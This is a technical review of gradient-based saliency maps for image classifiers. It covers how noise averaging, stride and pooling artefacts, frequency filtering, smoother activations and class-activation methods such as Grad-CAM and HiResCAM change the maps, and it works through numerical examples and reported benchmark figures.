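Ye and Farnia suggest favouring fidelity when looking for the cause of a misclassification and stability when studying the data. However, they measure fidelity against the plain gradient, and Torop and colleagues' results suggest that a map can move away from the plain gradient and become a better guide to how the score behaves near the input.

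### How the noise level changes the ranking

The choice of σ also affects which pixels stand out. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the score as a sum of waves. The frequency ω of a wave is how fast it rises and falls as pixel values change. It is unrelated to how fast brightness changes across the image.

The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), so taking the gradient amplifies each wave in proportion to its frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer this as a reason why plain gradient maps look scattered. Fast ripples that barely affect the score can still dominate its derivative. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies each wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which removes the fast ones first. Together, the two steps multiply a wave by

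ω · exp(−σ²ω²/2),

which is largest at ω = 1/σ. SmoothGrad thus favours a band of frequencies, and the user selects the band by choosing the noise level.

Suppose the score varies with pixel A as a wave with a height of 1 and a frequency of 1, and with pixel B as a ripple with a height of 0.1 and a frequency of 20. The table gives the largest derivative of the score with respect to each pixel.

| Noise level σ | Pixel A | Pixel B | Higher rank |
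|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | B |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.21 | B |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.001 | A |

Both rankings are correct, because B matters more for tiny changes to the image and A matters more for larger ones. A user who tries several noise levels and keeps the map that looks most sensible is unknowingly choosing which size of change the map describes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a similar formula for a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them. That formula is doubtful because squaring removes the signs, so the gradients of a fast wave no longer cancel. For sin(ωx), the average approaches ω²/2 as the noise increases instead of falling to zero. Their conclusion that the noise level can reverse the ranking of the inputs still holds for this variant. If the score is 5·ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) + x₂ and x₁ = 0, the averaged squares are 0.03 for x₁ and 1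 for x₂ at σ = 0.1, but 4 and 1 at σ = 0.3, because more of the noisy copies have x₁ above 0.3.

One proposed remedy chooses the noise level that best matches the frequencies in the network's score, and another averages the squared gradients over many noise levels. The test removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how much of the prediction remained, so lower is better. On ImageNet, ordinary SmoothGrad scored 0.179 and the squared variant 0.157. Choosing the noise level for each image gave 0.187, and averaging over levels gave 0.169. Both remedies make the choice of noise less arbitrary, but on this test neither improved on squaring the gradients with the usual 10% noise.

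*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the remove-and-retrain test, had already shown the advantage of squaring. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation ranked pixels no better than chance, and SmoothGrad did not improve on them. The squared version of SmoothGrad did far better than chance, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies.

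The mean of the squared gradient equals the square of the mean gradient plus the variance. SmoothGrad keeps the mean and discards the variance, yet the variance alone was a good guide to the informative pixels, which suggests that the fluctuations are not meaningless. A derivative that keeps changing sign is little help in predicting whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, but the size of its fluctuations may indicate that the network is responding to that part of the image.

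### Noise, breadth or both

Averaging plain gradients can make a map look narrower just by removing noise. Suppose an object fills a quarter of the image and has a derivative of 1 at every pixel in every noisy copy, while the background derivatives vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single map has 71% of its magnitude outside the object. Averaging 50 copies reduces that share to 25%. Taking magnitudes before averaging, as Fu did, would leave the share at 71%.

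Speckle that is the same in every copy, like that of a linear score with random weights, remains.

The benefit measured on real networks is smaller than in this calculation. In the benchmark of rendered solids with a known target object, SmoothGrad placed a larger share of its total saliency on the target than the plain gradient, but only after tuning to 5% noise and 300 copies. With at least 10% noise and at most 100 copies, that share was at least 10 percentage points lower than with the tuned settings, and SmoothGrad was hardly better than the plain gradient.

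A smoothed map may also follow the image more than the network's decision. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomised the top layers of a trained network and compared SmoothGrad maps of 40 apple images before and after. The rank correlation was 0.75 with a random classifier layer and 0.81 when the last block of features was random too. It fell to 0.32 or below once earlier blocks were random. The study gives no figures for unsmoothed gradients, so it does not establish that averaging caused the high correlations.

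Averaging does not remove the excess breadth of guided backpropagation maps. In the hand-worked network with object pixel o, background pixel b and opposing detail p, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never closes a gate when all three pixels equal 1. While the gates stay open, every noisy copy gives the same guided map, (3, 1, 0), so the false mark on b remains in the average.

Averaging can also create a false mark in a guided map. With b = −0.1, both background gates are closed and a single guided map is (3, 0, 0). The noise opens those gates in 31% of the copies, so the averaged map becomes (3, 0.31, 0). The averaged plain gradient is still zero at b, because its two paths cancel in every copy. A trained network could produce similar false marks wherever a uniform background activates no filters, since noise adds faint edges that might activate some. Smilkov and colleagues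 saw a cleaner look in averaged guided maps, which is compatible with this effect.

Blurring a single finished map reduces noise with less computation than averaging. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that blurred maps from integrated gradients and from the gradient times the input usually located objects better than SmoothGrad did. But blurring also spread some of the attribution into neighbouring parts of the image that had no influence on the score.

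## Filtering out the artefacts of pooling and strides

Most explanations of speckle attribute it to ReLUs. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), for example, traces grainy maps to rapid changes in the output of ReLU networks. A rival explanation is downsampling, which shrinks the grid of positions through the network. ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid. The backward pass has to expand that grid again, and it spreads the signal unevenly.

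### A checkerboard without a ReLU

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses a single linear layer to demonstrate the problem. The layer applies a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16 by 16 image in which every pixel is 1. The filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), and the score is the sum of its outputs.

At this stride the windows don't overlap, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights, and that weight is its derivative. The gradient map is therefore the same small tile repeated 64 times:

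| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 |

The image is uniform, yet the derivatives at a quarter of its pixels have the opposite sign to the rest. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights once, so its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Overlapping windows can also produce these repeating patterns, which researchers call checkerboards. If a 3 by 3 filter moves two pixels at a time, some pixels lie in one window, some in two and some in four, so the map is uneven even when all nine weights are equal. A 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 2, which many residual networks use in their skip connections, sends no signal to three quarters of the positions.

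The −1 in the tile is a correct derivative, because brightening that pixel lowers the score. It is an artefact only because it depends on the pixel's place in the grid and not on what the image shows. The pattern is the same for every image, like the speckle of a linear score with random weights, so shattering does not cause it and SmoothGrad would leave it unchanged.

### One winner per window

Max-pooling causes a less regular kind of unevenness. The backward pass sends each window's whole signal to the position that held the largest value. Suppose a window holds 5, 4.9, 2 and 0, and a signal of 1 arrives from the layer above. The four positions receive 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the second value rises to 5.1, they receive 0, 1, 0 and 0. Average-pooling would give each position 0.25 in both cases.

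Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) point out in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that the runner-up in a max-pooling window may respond to a related part of the same feature, yet it is missing from the map. The resulting gaps can be large. If every 2×2 window receives a signal of 1 and the winners' positions are random, a quarter of the map's values are 1 and the rest are 0. Three quarters of the map's total squared value comes from differences between positions, and one quarter from its average level.

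Max-pooling also works as a gate, so unlike a stride it can add to shattering. By the path-counting argument of Balduzzi and colleagues, a ReLU layer halves the correlation between the gradients at two unrelated inputs. In a 2 by 2 pooling window, the maximum falls in the same position for both inputs a quarter of the time, so each pooling layer would divide the correlation by four. The five pooling layers of VGG-16 alone would reduce it to 1/1024, the same reduction as ten ReLU layers. The effect is smaller for similar images, because their maxima fall in the same position in most windows.

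### Tracing the fine detail to its source

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues looked for these effects in full-size networks. They described each saliency map as a sum of waves running across the image. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles that fit into the image, and speckle consists largely of high frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues analysed a different kind of frequency, which concerns changes in pixel values. In their work and in *DAVE* (2026), a saliency method for vision transformers, "low-pass filter" means averaging over altered inputs, whereas Muzellec and colleagues use the term for smoothing across the image.

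They first compared maps over 1,000 images. Gradient-based maps had more power at high spatial frequencies than maps from methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. This difference alone isn't very informative, since a method that hides large patches cannot produce fine detail.

They then followed the gradient backward through a ResNet50 and measured its balance of high and low frequencies at every layer. The share of high frequencies jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly level in between. An untrained network gave a similar curve, so training did not cause the jumps. When they replaced max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling, the high frequencies fell markedly.

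The jumps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure depends on the size of the map, which changes at the same steps. Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing layers of different sizes. The comparison with average-pooling avoids this problem, and it is evidence against the ReLU account because the high frequencies fell although the ReLUs stayed in place. But it changed pooling and strides together. Average-pooling also reduced the high frequencies in VGG-16, which has no strided convolutions, so max-pooling has an effect of its own. Reducing the stride of the pooling windows to 1 also helped, while increasing it from 2 to 4 made little difference.

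These measurements describe one map at a time. They suggest that downsampling causes much of the variation across pixels, but they don't test how much ReLUs contribute to variation across inputs.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the high frequencies carry information by using the gradient to predict the output for slightly altered images. A filtered gradient did almost as well as the full one, while zero gradients, shuffled gradients and random noise all did worse. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative.

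A filtered gradient still predicts how the score responds to broad changes in the image, but not how it responds to changes in single pixels. In the checkerboard example, a filter that removes the pattern leaves a derivative of 0.5 at every pixel. If all four pixels of a window brighten by 0.1, the full and the filtered gradient both correctly predict a rise of 0.2. If only the pixel with the weight of −1 brightens by 0.1, the score falls by 0.1, but the filtered gradient predicts a rise of 0.05.

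### FORGrad and its cutoff

Muzellec and colleagues propose a remedy called FORGrad, short for "Fourier Reparation of the Gradients". It splits the gradient into its spatial frequencies, removes those above a cutoff, and reassembles the rest before the saliency method uses it. For each combination of network and saliency method, they tried many cutoffs on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score. They then tested the chosen cutoffs on 1,280 other images.

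The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels from most to least salient according to the map. The insertion score is the average probability of the class as the pixels are restored, so higher is better. Deletion removes the pixels from the full image in the same order, and its score is the same average, so lower is better.

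Suppose an image has four pixels, and the network gives the class a probability of 0.9 if it sees both A and B, 0.5 if it sees one of them, and 0.1 if it sees neither. Averaging over the four steps gives these scores:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

These scores depend only on the ranking of the pixels, as does the patch-replacement test that Samek and colleagues used, so a better faithfulness score doesn't show that a map has the right spatial extent.

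Muzellec and colleagues tested seven gradient-based methods, including guided backpropagation. The faithfulness scores for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Without filter | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |
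| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Guided backpropagation scored higher without the filter than the plain gradient did with it. It also gained less from filtering, as expected if guided maps contain less speckle to begin with. SmoothGrad gained the most, perhaps because averaging over noisy copies leaves fixed checkerboards for the filter to remove. RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times, had the highest score, 0.41, but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with about 7 for guided backpropagation with the filter.

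Most of the gain came from insertion. In a second run, which used random noise instead of blank pixels, the filter raised guided backpropagation's insertion score from 0.33 to 0.39 but worsened its deletion score from 0.05 to 0.07. The plain gradient showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that restoring a solid patch soon makes the image recognisable, while removing scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole image.

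A control experiment supports this explanation. Muzellec and colleagues scored random maps unrelated to the network. Maps with a single smooth blob had a deletion score of 0.205, and maps with the same values scattered over the image scored 0.138 (lower is better). Scattered maps also did slightly better on the combined score, so a bias towards smooth maps can't explain FORGrad's gains.

The filter did not make any method more sensitive to what the network had learned. The methods that had failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues still failed it after filtering.

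### Why filtering can widen a map

A low-pass filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. Neighbouring errors with opposite signs cancel, which removes speckle. At the edge of an object, the averaging also mixes object with background and spreads part of the signal outward.

Suppose an object four pixels wide sits in a row of twelve pixels. The true signal is 2 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and downsampling adds an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 along the whole row. A filter that gives each pixel half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's removes the alternating pattern, but it also turns the edge from 0 to 2 into the steps 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The table shows the share of the map's total magnitude that falls outside the object, with a one-pixel object for comparison.

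| Map | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel object, with pattern | 50% | 12.5% |
| Four-pixel object, no pattern | 0% | 12.5% |
| One-pixel object, with pattern | 79% | 50% |
| One-pixel object, no pattern | 0% | 50% |

The filter narrows a noisy map but widens a clean one, which harms maps of small objects most. FORGrad's filter can be much stronger than this one. In one example using gradient times input, the best cutoff was 10 cycles per image, so the shortest remaining wavelength is about 22 pixels. A single marked pixel would become a spot more than 20 pixels across, and a sharp cutoff would surround it with faint ripples. Muzellec and colleagues found the map too diffuse to read at a cutoff of 5.

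Filtering also can't correct the overly broad maps that guided backpropagation produces. If the sign filter leaves a false mark on a cat in a map for "dog", the mark covers a large, continuous area, so it consists mostly of low frequencies, which low-pass filtering preserves.

### Replacing the strided layers

Herdt and colleagues tried to prevent the checkerboard instead of filtering it out afterwards. To see which cells a network uses to detect tumours in tissue samples, they computed saliency maps at hidden layers, where checkerboards were severe.

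Their main method builds a bilinear surrogate, a copy of the network with different downsampling. They replace each strided convolution except the first with a stride-1 convolution, a bilinear step that shrinks the grid by blending neighbouring values, and a second stride-1 convolution. They train these new layers to reproduce the original convolution's output and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

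A simpler method keeps the original network and changes only the backward pass. It shifts the signal leaving each strided layer by zero or one position along each axis and averages the four versions, which applies a small blur at the layer where the pattern arises. In the checkerboard example, every pixel then receives the mean of the four weights, 0.5. A third method does the same averaging in the forward pass, which alters the network's predictions.

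| Method | Fall in total variation of gradient maps | Accuracy of ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 73.29% |
| Bilinear surrogate | 12.6% | 73.12% |
| Averaging in the backward pass | 19.5% | 73.29% |
| Averaging in the forward pass | 21.8% | 53.25% |

The surrogate also reduced total variation by 10.5% for DeepLIFT and 8.6% for integrated gradients. Insertion scores improved by 2.14%, while deletion scores worsened by 11.4%, the same trade-off as with FORGrad. Averaging in the forward pass gave the smoothest maps, but they were not very faithful by either score.

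Most of the total variation remained in every case. Some of it is real detail, but the checkerboard evidently accounts for only part of the unevenness. An early version of the paper, which covered fewer layers, averaged every map over 20 noisy copies and reported a larger fall for the surrogate, 31.5% for the gradient. This is consistent with SmoothGrad removing other noise but leaving the checkerboard.

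The evidence is also less direct for ordinary saliency maps, which show pixels rather than hidden layers. In Herdt and colleagues' ResNet34 examples, the pixel maps looked smooth even in the original network. Their pixel maps of tissue were noisy, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the noise came from strides, and they didn't test guided backpropagation.

A surrogate's map may also differ from the original's for reasons unrelated to checkerboards, because two functions can have almost equal outputs but very different gradients. The function used earlier to illustrate SmoothGrad, whose slope alternates between 3 and −1, stays within 0.02 of a straight line with a slope of 1. If the original network resembles the jagged function and the surrogate resembles the line, the smoother map is correct only for the surrogate. Averaging in the backward pass removes the need for a surrogate,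 but the result is no longer the gradient of any known function.

### Later comparisons

An independent test of FORGrad found smaller gains. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) compared it with their own method, Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to predict the pixel ranking that gives the best insertion and deletion scores. FORGrad raised the faithfulness of the plain gradient from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407, while Ra-NEM scored 0.607.

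That gap is probably overstated. Møller and colleagues label all these figures as ResNet50 results, but the unfiltered scores are identical to their averages over four networks. Their separate ResNet50 results give 0.396 for the plain gradient. If the filtered scores are also averages, the comparable figure for Ra-NEM is 0.494. Averaging would also help explain the small gains, because one of the four networks was a vision transformer, and Muzellec and colleagues had found that filtering helps vision transformers less. Ra-NEM also has the advantage of training directly on the measure used to judge it, whereas FORGrad tunes only a single cutoff.

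Satkiewicz and colleagues change the backward pass by letting weakly inactive ReLUs pass some signal and by dividing each pooling window's signal among its strongest positions. On mosaics of several photographs, this raised the share of the map on the target class from 0.634 to 0.746 for ResNet50, while SmoothGrad reached 0.640. They did not test FORGrad, and because they softened ReLUs and pooling together, the result doesn't show which causes more of the noise.

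Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, criticise FORGrad because it uses the same cutoff for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. Their own method alters the low and high frequencies of the input image separately and accumulates the resulting gradients. Giving more weight to the high frequencies produced the best insertion scores for two of five networks. This shows that fine detail in the image can matter to a network, but not that fine detail in the gradient is informative. They did not run FORGrad for comparison.

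Their localisation results are more relevant to spatial extent. Choosing the balance of frequencies for each image to maximise a quick version of the insertion score improved insertion on all five networks. But on Inception-v3 the share of the map inside the object's bounding box fell from 76.5% to 75.7%, and only three of the ten localisation comparisons across the five networks improved significantly. FORGrad also chooses its cutoff to maximise a score based on insertion, so its maps need a separate check of how much falls outside the object.

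## Smoother activations, coarser maps and vision transformers

FORGrad and the bilinear surrogate both leave a network's ReLUs in place. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba, Smith and Azizpour instead replaced the ReLUs before training, so that the network itself would have a smoother gradient and its maps would need no cleaning afterwards.

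### Measuring how grainy a map is

Their measure is the expected frequency. As in FORGrad, it describes the map as a sum of waves running across the image. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at ω cycles per image, then

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω,

which is the map's average spatial frequency. A map with half its power at 5 cycles and half at 95 has an expected frequency of 50. Before the calculation, they replace each pixel's value with its rank, so that a few very strong pixels cannot dominate the result.

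They want to know how much the network relies on fast variation, meaning how abruptly its score changes as the pixel values change. Nobody can compute that directly for a full-size network, so they infer it from the gradient map. They prove that, for images whose neighbouring pixels are similar, a network whose function changes more sharply has a gradient map with more power at high spatial frequencies. Pixel values change gradually across a photograph, and wherever they cross a sharp transition in the function, the gradient jumps between neighbouring pixels.

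This would provide the missing connection between variation across inputs and variation across pixels. But the proof replaces the network with a kernel model, which bases its output on an image's similarity to the training images, and considers only one training image and one explained image. This setup differs greatly from a trained convolutional network, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

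### Replacing the ReLU

The replacement activation is SoftPlus, a ReLU with a rounded corner:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)).

The derivative of SoftPlus, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), replaces the forward gate. With a large β, SoftPlus is almost a ReLU. At β = 0.9, a unit passes 0.29 of the signal when z = −1 and 0.71 when z = 1, whereas a ReLU passes 0 and 1. In the earlier function ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), the slope changes by 3 between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01. Replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus at β = 0.9 reduces that change to 0.01.

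Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on small photographs, pictures of clothing and Imagenette. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. On every dataset the expected frequency rose with β on average, so sharper activations gave grainier maps. On Imagenette it was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for β = 0.9. (The paper's scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons matter.)

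These networks were not very accurate because, to compare them fairly, the researchers stopped training once validation accuracy reached 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on the clothing images. When they removed this cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the networks with smoother activations ended with lower accuracy. The researchers had expected this, since a network can't use fast variation for prediction if it can't learn it.

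Halving the graininess doesn't prove that the kinks in the ReLU caused it, because the network may have learned less fine structure altogether. At β = 0.9, the gate needs a change in z of almost 5 to go from 0.1 to 0.9, so each unit is nearly linear over a wide range.

Further tests fit poorly with the idea that shattering causes speckle. Greater depth hardly changed the spatial spectrum, although the theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues predicts that correlations fall quickly with depth. Skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies, although the same theorem predicts that they slow shattering. Batch normalisation greatly increased the high frequencies, which agrees better with Balduzzi and colleagues, because they found the pattern of gates they assumed only in networks with batch normalisation.

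### The explanation gap

Many methods make smoother maps by explaining, in effect, a smoother function than the network computes. SmoothGrad's map, for instance, is the exact gradient of the network's average over noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues call the network f and its substitute f̃, and define the explanation gap as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the data. For most methods nobody knows f̃, so they use a stand-in, the absolute difference between the method's expected frequency and the plain gradient's. The gap can be read from the table by comparing each row with the top one.

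| Method | ReLU network | SoftPlus network, β = 0.9 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.202 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.181 |

The paper prints 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet50, but the gap of 0.130 beside it implies 0.133.

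SmoothGrad has a gap of 0.104 in the ReLU network and about 0.005 in the SoftPlus network, where there is little left for averaging to remove. Guided backpropagation smoothed the ReLU network's maps almost as much as SmoothGrad did, but it made ResNet50's maps grainier. Expected frequency cannot distinguish speckle from sharp edges, and guided maps emphasise edges. Nie and colleagues had also seen a grid-like texture in guided maps of ResNet-50.

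A large gap shows that a map differs from the gradient, but a small gap is weak evidence that the two are similar, because moving every mark to the other side of the image would leave the expected frequency unchanged. Integrated gradients, for example, has a gap of only 0.007 in the ReLU network, even though it averages over other images and multiplies by the pixel values.

### Grad-CAM and the cost of enlarging a map

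In three of the four networks, Grad-CAM has by far the largest gap. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where units respond to parts of objects but still have positions. Write Aᵏ for the activations of channel k and y for the class score. The weight αₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all positions, and the map is

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ).

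The ReLU here removes regions that count against the class. Without it, the error in an ImageNet localisation test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using guided backpropagation's rule to compute the weights lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%, but made the maps less specific to the class.

The map has the same resolution as the layer it is computed from. In ResNet50's last layer, that is 7 by 7 positions, each standing for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear upsampling enlarges the map to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values. Suppose a single central position has the value 1 and all others are 0.

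| Measure | One 32 by 32 block | After bilinear upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels above zero | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Pixels above 15% of the maximum | 1,024 | 2,344 |
| Pixels above half the maximum | 1,024 | 680 |
| Share of the total outside the block | 0% | 44% |

Upsampling thus quadruples the area with any marking, but shrinks the area above half the maximum. The region more than doubles at 15% of the maximum, the threshold Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw their bounding boxes. If the unit had responded to a detail 10 pixels wide, even the original block would be ten times too large.

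### Multiplying by guided backpropagation

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The product is zero wherever either map is zero, so it cannot mark more pixels than the map that marks fewer. For example, a 4-by-4-pixel image might have a dog in the upper-left quarter and a cat in the lower-right quarter. The 2-by-2 Grad-CAM map for "dog" has a 1 in the upper left and zeros elsewhere.

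| Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, enlarged | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 4, 3, 0, 0 |
| 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0.75, 0.56, 0.19, 0 | 3, 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0.25, 0.19, 0.06, 0 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The guided map has 62.5% of its total outside the dog, the enlarged map has 23%, and their product has 9%. Most of the cat disappears in the product. The false mark just beside the dog remains, though weaker, because the enlarged map extends over it. The dog's fourth pixel is still zero because it is zero in the guided map.

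Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map explained. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so the guided backpropagation maps on their own conveyed no usable information about the class.

The researchers also compared each map with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for their product. Grad-CAM's coarse map therefore accounts for nearly all of the product's improvement over guided backpropagation. All three correlations are low, and the comparison probably favours Grad-CAM because covering patches also produces a coarse map.

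Multiplying a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map doesn't fix guided backpropagation's other weakness, its low sensitivity to the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising the weights changed Grad-CAM maps but left Guided Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged. Their later correction about the lower layers in guided backpropagation probably applies to Guided Grad-CAM too. Its fine detail comes entirely from the guided backpropagation map, and the smooth changes in brightness from the Grad-CAM map barely alter that detail.

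Grad-CAM can also make the region too small. Arras and colleagues found that some Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere, which happens when the weighted sum is negative or zero at every position. They excluded those images from their analysis. Guided Grad-CAM would also be blank for those images, whatever the guided backpropagation map contained.

### HiResCAM's correction

Grad-CAM also makes maps too broad by averaging the gradients over positions. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at two positions, and the class score weights them by 2 and 0, so the second position has no influence on the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives the map (4, 4), which makes both positions look equally important.

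HiResCAM, the method of Draelos and Carin, multiplies before summing:

L = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) · Aᵏ, separately at each position.

This gives (8, 0). If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the score is the sum of these products, apart from a constant, so HiResCAM cannot mark a position that contributes nothing. This is not guaranteed for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

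Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a modified ResNet-34. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM region to be larger. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM in 71% of answers and HiResCAM in 14%, but for potted plants they chose Grad-CAM in 22% and HiResCAM in 68%. So Grad-CAM's gradient averaging usually widens the map.

Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless matched the objects' outlines slightly better. With the best threshold for each method, the overlap with the true outline was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the same network. Draelos and Carin argue that this favours Grad-CAM for finding objects but not for explaining networks, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks. In chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM's maps indicated that the network had detected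 them in the lungs.

The correction makes no difference for a standard ResNet, which averages each channel over all positions before its final layer. Every position in a channel then has the same weight, so the two methods give identical maps. Draelos and Carin had to remove that averaging step from their networks to compare the methods.

The criticism that Grad-CAM explains a smoother substitute for the network is weaker for ResNet50, where the map's values before Grad-CAM's final ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor and the bias. The map therefore shows exactly what each of the 49 positions contributes. Grad-CAM still has its largest gap on ResNet50, but the gap there reflects low resolution. Upsampling introduces the approximation by assigning each contribution to the pixels underneath, when the unit may have used only a few of them or drawn on pixels well outside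 its block. The criticism is fairer for networks where Grad-CAM averages unequal gradients, because the map then follows a calculation that the network did not perform.

### Fusion-CAM and the reward for coverage

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, start from the opposite complaint, that Grad-CAM maps are noisy and cover too little of the object. They combine Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which uses each channel's activations as a mask and weights the channel by the score of the masked image. They first remove the weakest 10% of the Grad-CAM map. Then they add the two maps, weighting each by how much the image it leaves visible raises the class score above that of a black image. Finally, they merge this sum, L₁, with the Score-CAM map, L₂, after weighting both again in the same way:

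L = S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂)/2, where S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|.

S is high where the maps agree. The formula is meant to suppress noise that appears in only one map, but it barely reduces faint noise. If one map has 0.2 at a pixel and the other has 0, S is 0.8 and the result is 0.18. Values of 0.8 and 0 give a result of 0.48. Multiplying the maps, as Guided Grad-CAM does, would give zero in both cases.

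On ImageNet with ResNet50, the results were:

| Method | Average drop | Increase in confidence | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32% | 30.15% | 61.19 | 18.23 | 0.03 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13% | 32.85% | 64.90 | 21.13 | 4.0 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25% | 42.25% | 67.12 | 19.26 | 4.2 |

The average drop is the percentage by which the class probability falls when the photograph is multiplied by the map. Broad maps score well on it, because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and scores 0%, the best possible result. The increase in confidence is the share of images whose probability rises under the mask. It partly guards against this, because the same uniform map would score 0% on it, the worst possible result. Fusion-CAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on deletion.

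Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps alone lowered the average drop to 17.96%, which is almost two thirds of the total improvement over Grad-CAM. Dekdegue and colleagues show that wider maps preserve more of what the network needs, but not that the added pixels matter. The merged map is also not the gradient of any known function, so the objection about substitutes applies at least as strongly as before.

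### Gradient artefacts without ReLUs

Vision transformers can be used to test whether messy gradients require ReLU gates. A typical one cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. Attention layers replace each token with a weighted mix of all tokens, using weights computed from the tokens. The usual activation function is GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. Unlike ReLU, GELU has no kink, so its gradient never jumps.

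The gradient maps still have artefacts, including visible grids. *DAVE* traces these artefacts to the patches and to attention. Cutting the image into patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so the mechanism that causes checkerboards in strided layers applies here too, with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels.

Attention adds an instability of its own. *DAVE* writes each layer as F(X) = L(X)·X + B, an operator L that depends on the input, applied to that same input, plus a constant. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

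derivative = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) · X.

For example, the second part can dominate when f(x) = (1 + 0.01 · sin(100x)) · x. Near x = 1, the operator in brackets stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the derivative varies between about 0 and 2.

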